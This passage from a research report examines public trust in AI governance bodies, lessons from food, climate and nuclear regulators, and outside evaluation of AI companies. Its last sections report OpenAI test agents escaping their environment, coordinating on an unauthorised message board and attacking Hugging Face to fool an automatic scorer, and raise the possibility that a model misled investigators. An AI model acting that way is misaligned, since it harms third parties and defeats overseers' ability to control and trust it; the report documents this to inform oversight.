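| Expert panel | +1.14 | 41% | 9% | 28% |
| Paid contractors | +0.09 | 14% | 35% | 9% |
| Jury of users | −0.55 | 28% | 27% | 18% |
| Algorithm | −0.68 | 30% | 34% | 51% |

The contractors' score follows from the other three, because the four must average zero. Some participants named more than one process, so the percentages can add up to more than 100.

Expert panels scored about 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 points higher than juries, and neither gap is likely to be due to chance. The researchers had expected juries to score highest because they were the most democratic option. Expert panels also scored one point higher than paid contractors, but that gap could easily be due to chance. The standard errors on these comparisons were about 0.6 points, so the study was too small to detect a modest difference and does not show that people regard contractors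 and experts as equally legitimate.

Participants seemed to value the experts' knowledge more than their independence. Half of those who found the panel most trustworthy mentioned its training and knowledge, but only 8 per cent of those who found it most impartial mentioned its independence from Facebook. This is relevant to Anthropic, which stresses that its trustees have no financial stake. Since Christiano left, the trustees have chosen nobody known mainly for work on AI. However, participants may have rarely mentioned the experts' independence because they assumed it. A quarter suspected that contractors would follow Facebook's agenda, while only 2 per cent suspected this of the experts.

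Agreement with the decision mattered much more than who had made it. Each step on a five-point scale of agreement raised the legitimacy score by 1.87 points, slightly more than the gap between decisions made by experts and those made by algorithms, and moving from complete disagreement to complete agreement raised it by about 7.4 points. Agreement on its own explained 27 per cent of the variation in scores. The researchers had assigned the decisions at random, so this is fairly good evidence that agreement caused the higher ratings.

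Expertise also did not clearly soften people's reactions to decisions they disliked. They marked down the expert panel about as much as they did the other processes. This is discouraging for AI boards, which most need legitimacy when people dislike their decisions.

The experiment probably overstates the importance of agreement in some ways. Satisfaction with the handling of the case was one of the five questions in the legitimacy score, so part of the link between agreement and legitimacy is built into the measure, although Pan and colleagues found consistent results when they analysed the questions separately. They also tried to choose posts that divided opinion. Most people have a view on whether a racist post should stay up, but few have one on whether a particular AI model is ready for release. To judge a release decision, people may have to rely more on their impression of the body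 that made it, or on the opinions of politicians and commentators they trust.

The panel in the experiment was also anonymous. One participant asked, "what are the experts experts in?", and the study did not specify their expertise. Google's council had eight named members, and objections to one of them were enough to end it. People may like the idea of an expert panel more than any actual panel.

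An older institution can survive an unpopular decision. Pan and colleagues cite the political scientist James Gibson, who studies the "reservoir" of goodwill that helps people accept rulings they dislike. After the US Supreme Court settled the disputed 2000 presidential election, the losing side complied quickly and the court's standing did not measurably fall. The court had had two centuries to build that goodwill. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, were little known even to many of the company's employees when they made its most controversial decision.

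### Whose confidence?

Few of the people who visibly lost confidence in these bodies were ordinary citizens. Opposition from employees and academics ended Google's council. Pressure from employees and investors reversed the OpenAI board's decision, and two state officials then rewrote the rules for its successor. Law professors, journalists and bloggers have made most of the criticisms of Anthropic's Trust.

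These groups' reactions are a poor guide to the public's because the public has different interests. Investors bought a record amount of Anthropic's shares in November 2026, after the company published the Trust's powers and limits. Some may have admired the Trust, but others may have been reassured that the founders and shareholders could get rid of it. That power should worry a citizen who wants the Trust to be able to stop a dangerous model.

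The public has little trust in AI company leaders, which could lead people either to distrust a board because those leaders set it up or to welcome it as a check on them. Most people probably have no opinion of such boards, because they have never heard of them.

Letters, votes and dates from these cases show how a body lost the support of people it needed, and that a legal power can fail within days if staff refuse to accept its use. Without polling, the cases can't show whether public confidence rose or fell, or whether participation, process or results matter most to the public. There are also only four cases, they differ in almost every respect, and three became well known largely because of a quarrel. A committee that quietly persuaded executives to delay a model might deserve more confidence than any of these bodies, but the public would have no way of knowing.

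## What has rebuilt trust in experts in other fields?

The best-known example of experts regaining public trust is British food regulators after the "mad cow" crisis of the 1990s. Most people who have heard of them now trust them. But nobody asked the public the same question before and after the reforms, so surveys cannot show how much of the recovery the reforms caused. Claims about rebuilding trust in climate science after 2009, and in nuclear waste management in Sweden and Finland, have the same weakness. Experiments on how individual experts' behavior affects trust are better controlled, but they mostly use invented scientists with no history.

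### Low trust and broken trust

The Food Standards Agency's *Understanding Consumer Trust in the FSA and Food System*, co-written with the research company Ipsos, separates low trust from distrust, a suspicion that may rest on evidence. It describes distrust as more likely to change what people do. Someone who has never heard of a regulator and someone who thinks it lied to him may both tell a pollster that they do not trust it. The first needs to learn what the regulator does, while the second needs evidence that it has stopped doing whatever harmed him. A friendly publicity campaign may only annoy the second person.

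An institution has repaired trust only if the people who lost it have regained it. A rise in average trust could come entirely from people who used to have no opinion. To show repair, researchers need to ask the same question after the breach and after the remedy, and ideally before the breach too. They also need to rule out other causes, since anger fades and governments change even without reform.

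The best way to repair trust also depends on the kind of breach. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Peter Kim and colleagues asked people to judge a job applicant accused of filing an incorrect tax return in an earlier job. An apology repaired trust better than a denial when she was accused of not knowing the rules, but a denial worked better when she was accused of doing it deliberately, presumably because apologising for dishonesty confirms it. When evidence of guilt came out later, though, applicants who had apologised did better than those who had denied it. Experts can therefore gain by admitting honest mistakes, but neither an apology nor a denial easily restores trust in experts who have lied.

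### British food after mad cow disease

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE) is a fatal brain disease of cattle that spread through British herds in the 1980s. Ministers and officials repeatedly told the public that beef was safe. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that the disease had probably passed to humans, causing a fatal illness called variant CJD. The public felt betrayed, according to *Findings and Conclusions* (2000), the report of the official BSE Inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips.

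The public could see the evidence growing against the early theory that BSE would behave like scrapie, a disease of sheep, and the BSE Inquiry did not find that the government had hidden the science. But it found that the government never told people it had come to think transmission to humans more likely. Some reassurances also left out that beef was safe only if the industry followed the precautions against BSE. The article *BSE in the UK* traces the failure to the first official risk assessment, which did not spell out its uncertainties. Officials then told the public nothing about those uncertainties, apparently because they feared an overreaction.

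The farming ministry had been responsible for both food safety and farmers, and many people suspected that it put farmers first. In April 2000 the government moved food safety to a new Food Standards Agency, which operates at arm's length from ministers and can publish advice without their agreement. Its board has discussed and decided food policy in public from the start. Krebs (2005), the agency's first chairman, wrote that 50 to 100 people usually attended board meetings and that 1,800 more watched his last one online. He contrasted this with an older habit of making a decision, announcing it and then defending it.

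There is no good measure of trust from before the reform. Hansard (2002) records a health minister telling Parliament that the farming ministry had run no comparable surveys before 2000. The nearest substitute is a poll by the research company MORI for the Cabinet Office. Farmers Weekly's *Government not trusted on food safety* (1999) reports that most respondents did not trust the government to tell the truth about food safety, although 86 per cent were confident in the food they ate. Hargreaves cites a MORI poll for the House of Lords in which fewer than one in five people would take a "government scientist" at their word. These polls show that the government had a serious trust problem, but their questions differed from those in the agency's later surveys.

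Just Food reports that the agency's own survey series began six months after the agency was created. Between that first survey and the one in 2002, the share of people who were very or fairly confident in the agency's role in protecting health rose from 50 to 60 per cent, according to the National Audit Office's *Improving Service Delivery* (2003).

This apparent recovery probably came from the agency becoming known to people who were willing to trust it, which is an achievement, but a different one from winning back people who felt betrayed. The share who had heard of the agency rose from 58 to 76 per cent, while the share who were "not very confident" in it barely moved, from 11 to 10 per cent. If only people who had heard of the agency expressed confidence in it, then confidence within that group fell from about 86 to 79 per cent.

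Later ratings are also hard to compare. In a survey described in *Quarterly public attitudes tracker* (Atkinson, 2010), 63 per cent were confident in the agency, but only 50 per cent of those who knew of it rated it as an organisation they could trust. The trust figure had been 44 per cent three months earlier, and the agency thought its survey methods probably explained the rise. *Quarterly Public Attitudes Tracker* (Bryson and Purdon, 2010), a review the agency commissioned, attributed part of the gap between trust and confidence to their different answer scales.

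*Food safety less of a concern in UK now than decade ago* (Food Safety News, 2012) reports that 64 per cent trusted the Food Standards Agency to do its job. The agency started a new survey in 2020, and *Food & You 2 trends* (Heard, Moore and colleagues, 2025) summarises its first years. The latest results, in the agency's *Food and You 2* (2026), cover people with at least some knowledge of the agency.

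| Date | Answer about the agency | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Confident in its role in protecting health | 50% | National Audit Office |
| 2002 | Confident in its role in protecting health | 60% | National Audit Office |
| March 2010 | Confident in its role in protecting health (different survey) | 63% | Atkinson |
| March 2010 | An organisation they can trust (seven-point scale) | 50% | Atkinson |
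| 2012 | Trust it to do its job | 64% | Food Safety News |
| Late 2022 | Trust it to make sure food is safe and "what it says it is" | 78% | Heard and colleagues |
| Mid-2023 | Trust it to make sure food is safe and "what it says it is" | 69% | Heard and colleagues |
| Mid-2025 | Trust it to make sure food is safe and "what it says it is" | 79% | Food Standards Agency |

The safest conclusion from the table is that most people who know of the agency have long trusted it. Its claim to have caused the recovery is weaker, because the crisis was receding anyway. FeedNavigator's *Is food safety less of a worry now?* (2003) reports that concern about BSE fell from 61 per cent in 2000 to 45 per cent in 2002. By March 2010 it was 16 per cent, according to Atkinson. People may have worried less because the agency reassured them, or because the epidemic was ending and fewer people were reading about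 it.

Food scares can fade quickly without any new institution. In a Food Standards Agency survey after the 2013 scandal over horsemeat in products sold as beef, 5 per cent of people named horsemeat as a worry without prompting. That fell to 2 per cent and then 1 per cent in the next two surveys. The agency also cites research that attributes part of the recovery after BSE to supermarkets, which had tightened their control over suppliers.

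The fall in 2023 shows that trust in the agency can change for reasons outside its control. Trust fell by 9 points in a few months even though the agency was still meeting in public, and trust in government was falling at the same time. Most people who stopped trusting the agency said they neither trusted nor distrusted it, and active distrust stayed at 1 to 2 per cent. Trust recovered within about two years, but this was a recovery from low trust rather than from a breach of trust.

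Openness did not make the agency seem neutral to everybody. In 2002 only a third of the public thought its information was independent and unbiased, and 23 per cent thought it reflected the food industry's views. A review the agency commissioned from Baroness Dean in 2005 was generally favourable, but many people she consulted objected to the agency's stance on genetically modified and organic food. The Independent's *Food watchdog is 'biased against organic food', says its own review* describes a "widespread loss of confidence" in the agency's independence. The newspaper had campaigned on the issue. Farmers Weekly's *Review slams FSA stance* reports more mildly that the review found the agency independent of government.

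Krebs said that the agency was always honest about the limits of the science, citing the possibility of BSE in sheep. *BSE in the UK* uses the same example to argue that the agency fell short because it admitted uncertainty but did not clearly set out the assumptions and value judgements behind its advice. Holding every meeting in public does not guarantee that people can follow a body's reasoning.

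### Climate scientists after the emails and the glacier error

In November 2009 a hacker published more than a thousand emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. Critics said the emails showed scientists manipulating data and keeping opponents out of journals. Two months later the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, admitted that its 2007 report was wrong to say the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The panel had taken the date from a report by the campaign group WWF that relied on a magazine article. Before this admission, the panel's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, had called an Indian government paper "voodoo science" when it questioned the alarm about the glaciers.

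British inquiries cleared the email writers of dishonesty, though the inquiry led by Sir Muir Russell criticised the scientists for not being open enough. The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, examined the IPCC's procedures and reported in August 2010. It found the assessment process successful overall, but criticised the panel's slow response to errors and its lack of a conflict-of-interest policy. Reviewers had questioned the glacier passage before publication, but the authors had not dealt with their comments properly.

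In 2011 the IPCC adopted a procedure for investigating alleged errors and publishing corrections, and began requiring its authors and officials to declare their interests. The InterAcademy Council had recommended that IPCC chairs serve for only one assessment, but the chair, Rajendra Pachauri, who was already on his second, stayed until 2015.

Survey results differ on whether much trust had been lost. *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (2013), by Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues, compares national surveys of Americans from before and after the Climategate emails came out. Trust in scientists as a source of information about global warming fell by about 8 points, to 74 per cent, between late 2008 and January 2010. Most of the loss was among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic values.

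The same surveys found that trust in the news media on global warming fell by 11 points and trust in television weather forecasters fell by 10, although the published emails were not the forecasters'. Something broader than the scandal probably contributed to the decline. Leiserowitz and colleagues concluded that the emails had an effect, but also considered the bad economy, the change of government, reduced news coverage and unusual weather as explanations.

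Jon Krosnick of Stanford University found no loss of trust. In his survey of about 1,000 Americans in June 2010, 71 per cent trusted what scientists say about the environment at least a moderate amount, compared with 70 per cent in 2009 and 68 per cent in 2008. Only 9 per cent both knew about the emails and thought they showed that climate scientists were untrustworthy. The two teams asked different questions, so trust may have fallen on one measure but not the other, or it may have fallen in January and recovered by June.

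Timing is the main problem with crediting the IPCC's reforms for a recovery in trust. Krosnick's respondents answered two months before the InterAcademy Council reported and about a year before the IPCC changed its rules. If trust had recovered by then, the reforms cannot have caused it. No survey seems to have measured public opinion of the IPCC itself before and after 2011, and few Americans would have had an opinion.

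Belief in global warming also fell and recovered, but this does not necessarily mean that trust in scientists recovered. The share of Americans who thought global warming was happening fell from 71 per cent in 2008 to 57 per cent in January 2010, and was back at 70 per cent by September 2012. By then the United States had just had its hottest July on record and a severe drought, which could have persuaded people directly.

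The reforms were still worth making, because a body that has a procedure for correcting errors deserves more trust than one whose chairman insults its critics, whether or not the public notices. But they did not win over the most hostile people. In Annenberg's 2023 survey, long after the new rules came in, conservatives still rated climate scientists much lower than liberals did.

### Nuclear waste and the right to refuse

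Sweden's nuclear companies needed somewhere to bury spent fuel, which stays dangerous for many thousands of years. Their jointly owned waste company, SKB, began test drilling around the country in the late 1970s and met fierce local opposition. At Kynnefjäll, in the south-west, residents kept watch on the site from 1980 until 2000 to stop the drilling.

In 1992 SKB changed its approach and asked municipalities to volunteer. Swedish municipalities have a legal right to refuse a repository, which the government can override only in narrow circumstances. Two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, let SKB study the idea and then held referendums. Voters rejected it by a large majority in Storuman in 1995 and by a small one in Malå in 1997, and SKB left both places.

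SKB then concentrated on areas that already had nuclear plants. A poll in April 2008 found 77 per cent support for hosting the repository in Östhammar and 83 per cent in Oskarshamn. SKB chose Östhammar in 2009, the local council agreed in 2020 and the government approved the plan in 2022. Finland followed a similar path. Its law gives the host municipality a veto, and the council of Eurajoki, which also had reactors, voted 20 to 7 in favour of a repository in January 2000.

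The right to refuse mainly sorted communities, so that SKB ended up with those that were willing. Storuman and Malå used the right to say no, and Kynnefjäll never changed its mind. These cases don't show that the right to refuse turned hostile communities into trusting ones. There is also no survey of Östhammar from before the change of approach to show whether opinion there had ever been much lower.

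The willing communities had other reasons to agree. Many residents worked in the industry or knew somebody who did, and some of the waste was already nearby. SKB's owners promised the two finalists a development package of 1.5 to 2 billion kronor, with three-quarters going to the municipality that did not get the repository. That split makes it hard to call the money a bribe, but Östhammar still stood to gain jobs and investment.

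Residents could accept the Swedish repository without trusting SKB to do careful work unsupervised, because the arrangements reduced how much they had to take on trust. A national fund that the industry pays into gave municipalities money to hire their own experts. The radiation regulator and an environmental court examined SKB's plans separately, and in 2018 the court told the government not to approve them until SKB had answered doubts about corrosion in its copper canisters.

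The right to refuse probably made agreement easier. Residents could let SKB investigate without giving up the power to stop it later, so they risked little by agreeing at first. In the United States, Congress picked Yucca Mountain in Nevada and overrode the state's formal objection in 2002, but the site still has no working repository. The two countries differ in many other ways, but the American case is no evidence that compulsion would have been quicker in Sweden.

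### Admitting mistakes

Experiments can isolate how a single behaviour affects trust in experts. In *No Harm in Being Self-Corrective* (2021), Marlene Altenmüller and colleagues tested whether researchers lose trust when they criticise their own work. Members of the public rated researchers as more trustworthy when the researchers were self-critical and when they said they would reform how they worked.

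A much larger study by Charles Ebersole and colleagues, *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right* (2016), surveyed 4,786 US adults using descriptions of scientists whose results others had failed to reproduce. Respondents judged the scientists more by their response to the failure than by whether they had originally been right.

Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme used a questionnaire that separates expertise from integrity and benevolence. Their participants read a science blog in which either the author or another scientist pointed out a flaw in the author's post. Participants thought the author more honest and better-intentioned when he pointed out the flaw himself, but admitting it also made him seem less expert. That trade-off should benefit an expert whom people already consider able but untrustworthy.

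Correcting the record seems to help trust much less when the audience did not know that anything was wrong. Farid Anvari and Daniël Lakens tested this in *The Replicability Crisis and Public Trust in Psychological Science* (2018), with 1,129 mostly European participants. One group read that many psychology findings had failed to replicate, a second also read criticism of researchers' practices, and a third read all of this plus a description of planned reforms. All three groups trusted past research less than a control group did. The group that read about the reforms also trusted future research less than the control group did, though not significantly less than the other two groups.

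In *No Replication, No Trust?* (2020), Tobias Wingen and colleagues showed that news of failed replications lowers trust in psychology, then tried to restore that trust. They told people that researchers had become more transparent, explained why the failures had happened, or reported that findings now replicated well. None of these significantly repaired trust, though Wingen and colleagues said their samples might have been too small to detect a modest effect.

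These results are more consistent than they seem. Altenmüller's and Hendriks's participants judged an individual who had a chance to show his character, whereas readers of news about psychology learned that a whole field was less reliable than they had thought, so it was reasonable for them to trust it less. Experts look better if they confess than if they are caught, but often worse than if nobody finds out. That is why they are tempted to keep quiet, and why their silence is so damaging when the truth emerges, as it did with BSE.

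### Humility and open data

Intellectual humility means recognising that one may be wrong. *The Effect of Seeing Scientists as Intellectually Humble* (2025), by Jonah Koetke and colleagues, reports five preregistered studies with 2,034 participants in total. In three of them, people who read about a humble scientist trusted the scientist and believed the research more than people who read about one lacking humility. In one study, they were also more willing to follow the scientist's recommendations. The effect did not depend on the scientist's sex or race, and it appeared across medical, psychological and climate topics.

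Since the comparison was between high and low humility, some of the gap may be a penalty for arrogance rather than a reward for modesty. In the main experiments, the researchers told participants how humble the scientist was. Real experts have to show humility in their own words, and a listener may hear "I could be wrong" as modesty, weakness or a way of avoiding blame. Koetke and colleagues tested some ways for scientists to express humility, but only in their last study.

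In *Open Science and Public Trust in Science* (2022), Tom Rosman and colleagues asked whether people trust research more when scientists publish their data, materials and computer code. A survey of 504 people in Germany found that they do, but an experiment with 588 people had less consistent results. Publishing data probably increases trust a little, if people notice it.

Rosman and colleagues also tested whether openness could offset the loss of trust caused by private funding. They expected people to mind a company's money less if the researchers made everything public, but found no evidence of this. Openness and independence seem to address different concerns. Published data let other scientists check for mistakes, but most readers will never look at the data and still want to know whose interests the researcher serves.

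### Disclosing who pays

Disclosing a conflict of interest often lowers trust, even in good research. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials for *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), and 269 replied. They randomly varied each trial's rigor and whether the summary named a drug company, a public agency or no one as the trial's funder. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when the summary named a company as when it named the public agency.

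The doctors discounted company trials by about the same amount whether the methods were weak or strong. Some discount is sensible, as Goldman's example of cancer drug research suggests, but a rigorous trial leaves less room for bias and should be discounted less. If trained doctors did not make that distinction with a description of the methods in front of them, ordinary readers of an AI safety report are unlikely to make it.

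Disclosure can also change how the adviser behaves. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had participants estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who could inspect it more closely. When advisers were paid more if the participants' estimates were accurate, they suggested $16.48 on average. When they were paid more if the estimates were high and kept this secret, they suggested $20.16. When they had to disclose this incentive, they suggested $24.16. Participants discounted the disclosed advice, but not by enough, and their estimates were less accurate than when the incentive was secret.

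One explanation is that advisers who have disclosed a conflict of interest feel free to exaggerate. The experiment was a game between strangers, and a scientist with a reputation to protect may act differently. The result is still a good reason not to assume that disclosing shareholdings at the end of a report solves the problem.

In *Values in Environmental Research* (2017), Kevin Elliott and colleagues had people read about a scientist who studied the health effects of the chemical BPA and who stated her values in some versions but not in others. Stating them tended to reduce her credibility, though the effect depended on whether readers shared those values and whether her conclusion went against them. An AI safety researcher who discloses belonging to the effective altruism movement may therefore lose some trust among people who didn't already know, but would probably lose more by saying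 nothing and having a critic reveal it.

### What could an AI company copy?

An AI company could copy the IPCC's rules fairly easily by publishing a procedure for investigating alleged errors in its safety reports, correcting errors openly, and listing what each author owns. The experiments suggest that admitting technical mistakes would make the company's researchers look more honest, particularly if outsiders were going to discover the mistakes anyway. Americans doubt AI scientists' integrity more than their competence, so for most safety researchers, looking more honest would be worth looking a little less expert.

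Trust is harder to rebuild after a broken promise than after a mistake. If a company misjudges what a model can do, people can attribute the error to a lack of competence and accept an apology. If it drops a safety commitment because keeping it has become expensive, they are more likely to see a failure of integrity, and Kim and colleagues found that apologies work poorly for such failures. Anthropic openly dropped its pledge to pause and gave reasons, but critics could reasonably see the decision as a failure of integrity.

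Humility carries over less well to AI developers because, unlike the scientists in Koetke's research, they sell the thing they are being humble about. When a developer says that nobody fully understands its models, listeners may take it as marketing, and a costly delay in releasing a model would convince them more.

Rosman's null result is the most discouraging for AI companies because it directly concerns private money. Publishing more test data would help specialists find errors and make the companies more trustworthy, but it probably would not remove the public's suspicion about who paid for the tests. The companies also can't publish everything, since some results would help people misuse a model.

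The Food Standards Agency's main advantage is that it sells no food and can publish a warning about a product without asking the manufacturer or a minister. No AI company can have this independence, because even if it televised its safety committee, it would still be discussing its own product. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, is a closer match, but it depends on the companies' cooperation, whereas food law gives the Food Standards Agency and local authorities enforcement powers.

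Companies might still benefit from a strong regulator. The Food Standards Agency describes a six-country comparison in which trust in food was high where people's trust in the state made up for their distrust of the industry. SKB is similar, because the nuclear companies owned it and it won agreement while a regulator, a court and a local council could each stop it. This would be harder in the United States, where most people doubt that the government can regulate AI effectively.

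The Swedish right to refuse has no obvious equivalent for an AI model. The local risk of a repository falls mostly on the people who live nearby, but a model reaches users in every country at once, so a town that refuses it is still exposed to what others do with it. A company could offer a veto to people who live near its data centres, but their consent to a building would not show whether they trusted the company's safety researchers.

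Company researchers should disclose their shares and funding, even though this is the measure most likely to reduce trust in them, because readers need the information to judge how far to rely on a reassuring report.

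## Do outside checks and public participation raise trust in AI governance?

Large majorities of people want outsiders to check on AI companies, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began allowing this. But there is hardly any evidence that these checks have made the public trust the companies more. Panels of ordinary citizens can impress the people who take part, but almost nobody else hears of them.

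### Wanting a check and trusting its result

In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 86 per cent of Americans supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9 per cent opposed it. Such strong support probably reflects the low trust in company leaders that the same poll found, since people who trusted those leaders would have less reason to want their work checked.

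Other surveys found similar support for outside checks. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national security think tank, 72 per cent of Americans wanted independent experts to run safety tests on AI. Social Europe (2026) describes a survey of 24,493 people in 11 countries, in which support for an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI ranged from about 60 per cent in Italy and South Korea to more than 80 per cent in the United Kingdom. The article dates the fieldwork to spring 2024 in one place and to 2024–2025 in another, but in either case people supported such an authority well before the events of 2026.

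In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, asked 1,007 likely voters about having government experts test the most advanced models before release for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or bioweapons. According to its *AI Toplines* (2026), 59 per cent supported the testing, 23 per cent opposed it and 18 per cent were not sure. The question included supporters' argument that testing would catch serious risks early, and critics' argument that it could give the government too much influence over private companies and slow American AI development.

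The gap between 86 and 59 per cent does not show that people prefer independent checks to government ones. Quinnipiac's question mentioned one drawback, while the AI Policy Institute gave its respondents a full argument against testing. Its other questions are easier to compare with one another:

| Measure | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing of advanced models | 59% | 56% | 65% |
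| A formal safety review before release | 65% | 64% | 66% |
| A law requiring companies to run safety tests before release | 71% | 72% | 72% |
| Required review, rather than voluntary | 65% | 70% | 62% |
| Government-led safety standards, rather than company-led | 62% | 67% | 61% |

Republicans were 9 points more favourable than Democrats to government testing, which would fit people's tendency to trust a government run by their own party. But with only about 350 respondents from each party, the gap could be due to chance. The parties otherwise differ little, and both prefer compulsory checks to voluntary ones by a wide margin.

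These figures all measure support for a check, not trust in what is being checked. A diner may want the council to inspect restaurant kitchens and still refuse to eat at one of the restaurants. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), a study with 302 survey respondents, Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues tested whether evidence of a check raises trust. People trusted an AI system more, and were more willing to use it, when it had a label certifying that auditors had approved it. The label had the most effect when the stakes were high.

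This is encouraging, but the situations were hypothetical and the study was about AI systems, not the companies that make them. The respondents were not told that the company had picked its own auditor, which people who read about AI evaluators in 2026 were likely to learn.

### Evaluators move in

Outsiders have tested AI models for years. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Embedded evaluators go further. They work inside the company with access to its internal systems, but an outside organisation pays them. Dario Amodei promised to admit such evaluators to Anthropic in September 2026, and Sam Altman then promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

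Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving this access to a team from METR. It reasons that some safety evidence is too sensitive to publish, but outsiders who have seen it can at least publish their conclusions.

Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can insist on narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to those redactions without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, has a narrow task and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

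OpenAI announced a more limited programme on 16 November. The table draws on the terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own proof, to publish what employees say |
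| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training by trial and error | One training run |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Help monitor and debug training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which Mowshowitz considers an embedded evaluator's main job. He still welcomes the programme because OpenAI chose credible assessors and gave them useful work without being forced to. Apollo also won a valuable right. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because the finding is unfavourable.

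Critics focused on the gap between the programme and Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages, and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an unapproved employee contacts Apollo, its assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

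Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and can approve the members of some of their teams. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which is a reason to discount its tone, but the terms it describes largely match those the assessors themselves announced.

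Governments have added some pressure for outside checks. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that President Trump presented a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, which encourages companies to partner with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Anthropic signed the accord, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its assessments support its commitments under the accord. Companies can meet those commitments with either a narrow review or a deep one.

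Illinois adopted an audit law in 2026, and California adopted a registry of auditors. A law makes it harder for a company to abandon outside audits when they become inconvenient, and a registry can set a minimum standard for auditors. Neither guarantees that auditors are independent if companies still choose and pay them. The Decoder reports that Amodei has called for federal law to go further, with compulsory testing by qualified third parties and a government agency able to block or withdraw a model, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

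Government checks are not always open to the public either. Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House reviewed its framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but would not publish it. The public, which the framework is meant to protect, therefore cannot see how the government proposes to examine these companies.

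### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed outside check so far came after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The disclosures began badly. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and that OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly on 21 July.

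OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike, among others, to validate key findings of its internal investigation, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It also invited the AI safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that their three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no fee, but used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models.

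OpenAI gave the outside reviewers about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and reasoned, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. The reviewers also spoke to nine researchers in some depth. On 26 August they published a 91-page report alongside OpenAI's own 37-page one. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

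The outsiders, Wijk and colleagues, also concluded that the agents could already produce the answers to the cybersecurity test and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. This corrected reports by The Decoder and other outlets that the agents had broken in to steal the answers.

Outside pressure also improved the evidence. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and initially supplied about 285 records, which it found through its own search. When the investigators pointed out what was missing, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided a much fuller set. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but the investigators could only ask for records and access, whereas American air accident investigators can demand records by law and do not need an invitation from the airline.

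The public still could not learn some important things from the report. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, which did not include whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The questions also did not cover earlier incidents in training or a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Anyone who wanted to know whether a similar incident could happen again would have had to rely on OpenAI.

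The investigators also could not question the internal model that made up about 95 per cent of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had shut it down. They had too many records to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, to analyse them. GPT-5.6 Sol made up the remaining 5 per cent or so of the attackers, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule out that it misled them.

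OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning in the public version, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers have to trust them on this, but the investigators had seen the material and were not paid a fee.

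Most outside readers will also never notice a footnote in which the investigators admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected "judgment calls we made" in drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. The admission makes them look more honest, but it also shows that depending on companies' goodwill can influence careful people's judgment even when they try to resist it.

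### The same funders, employers and friends

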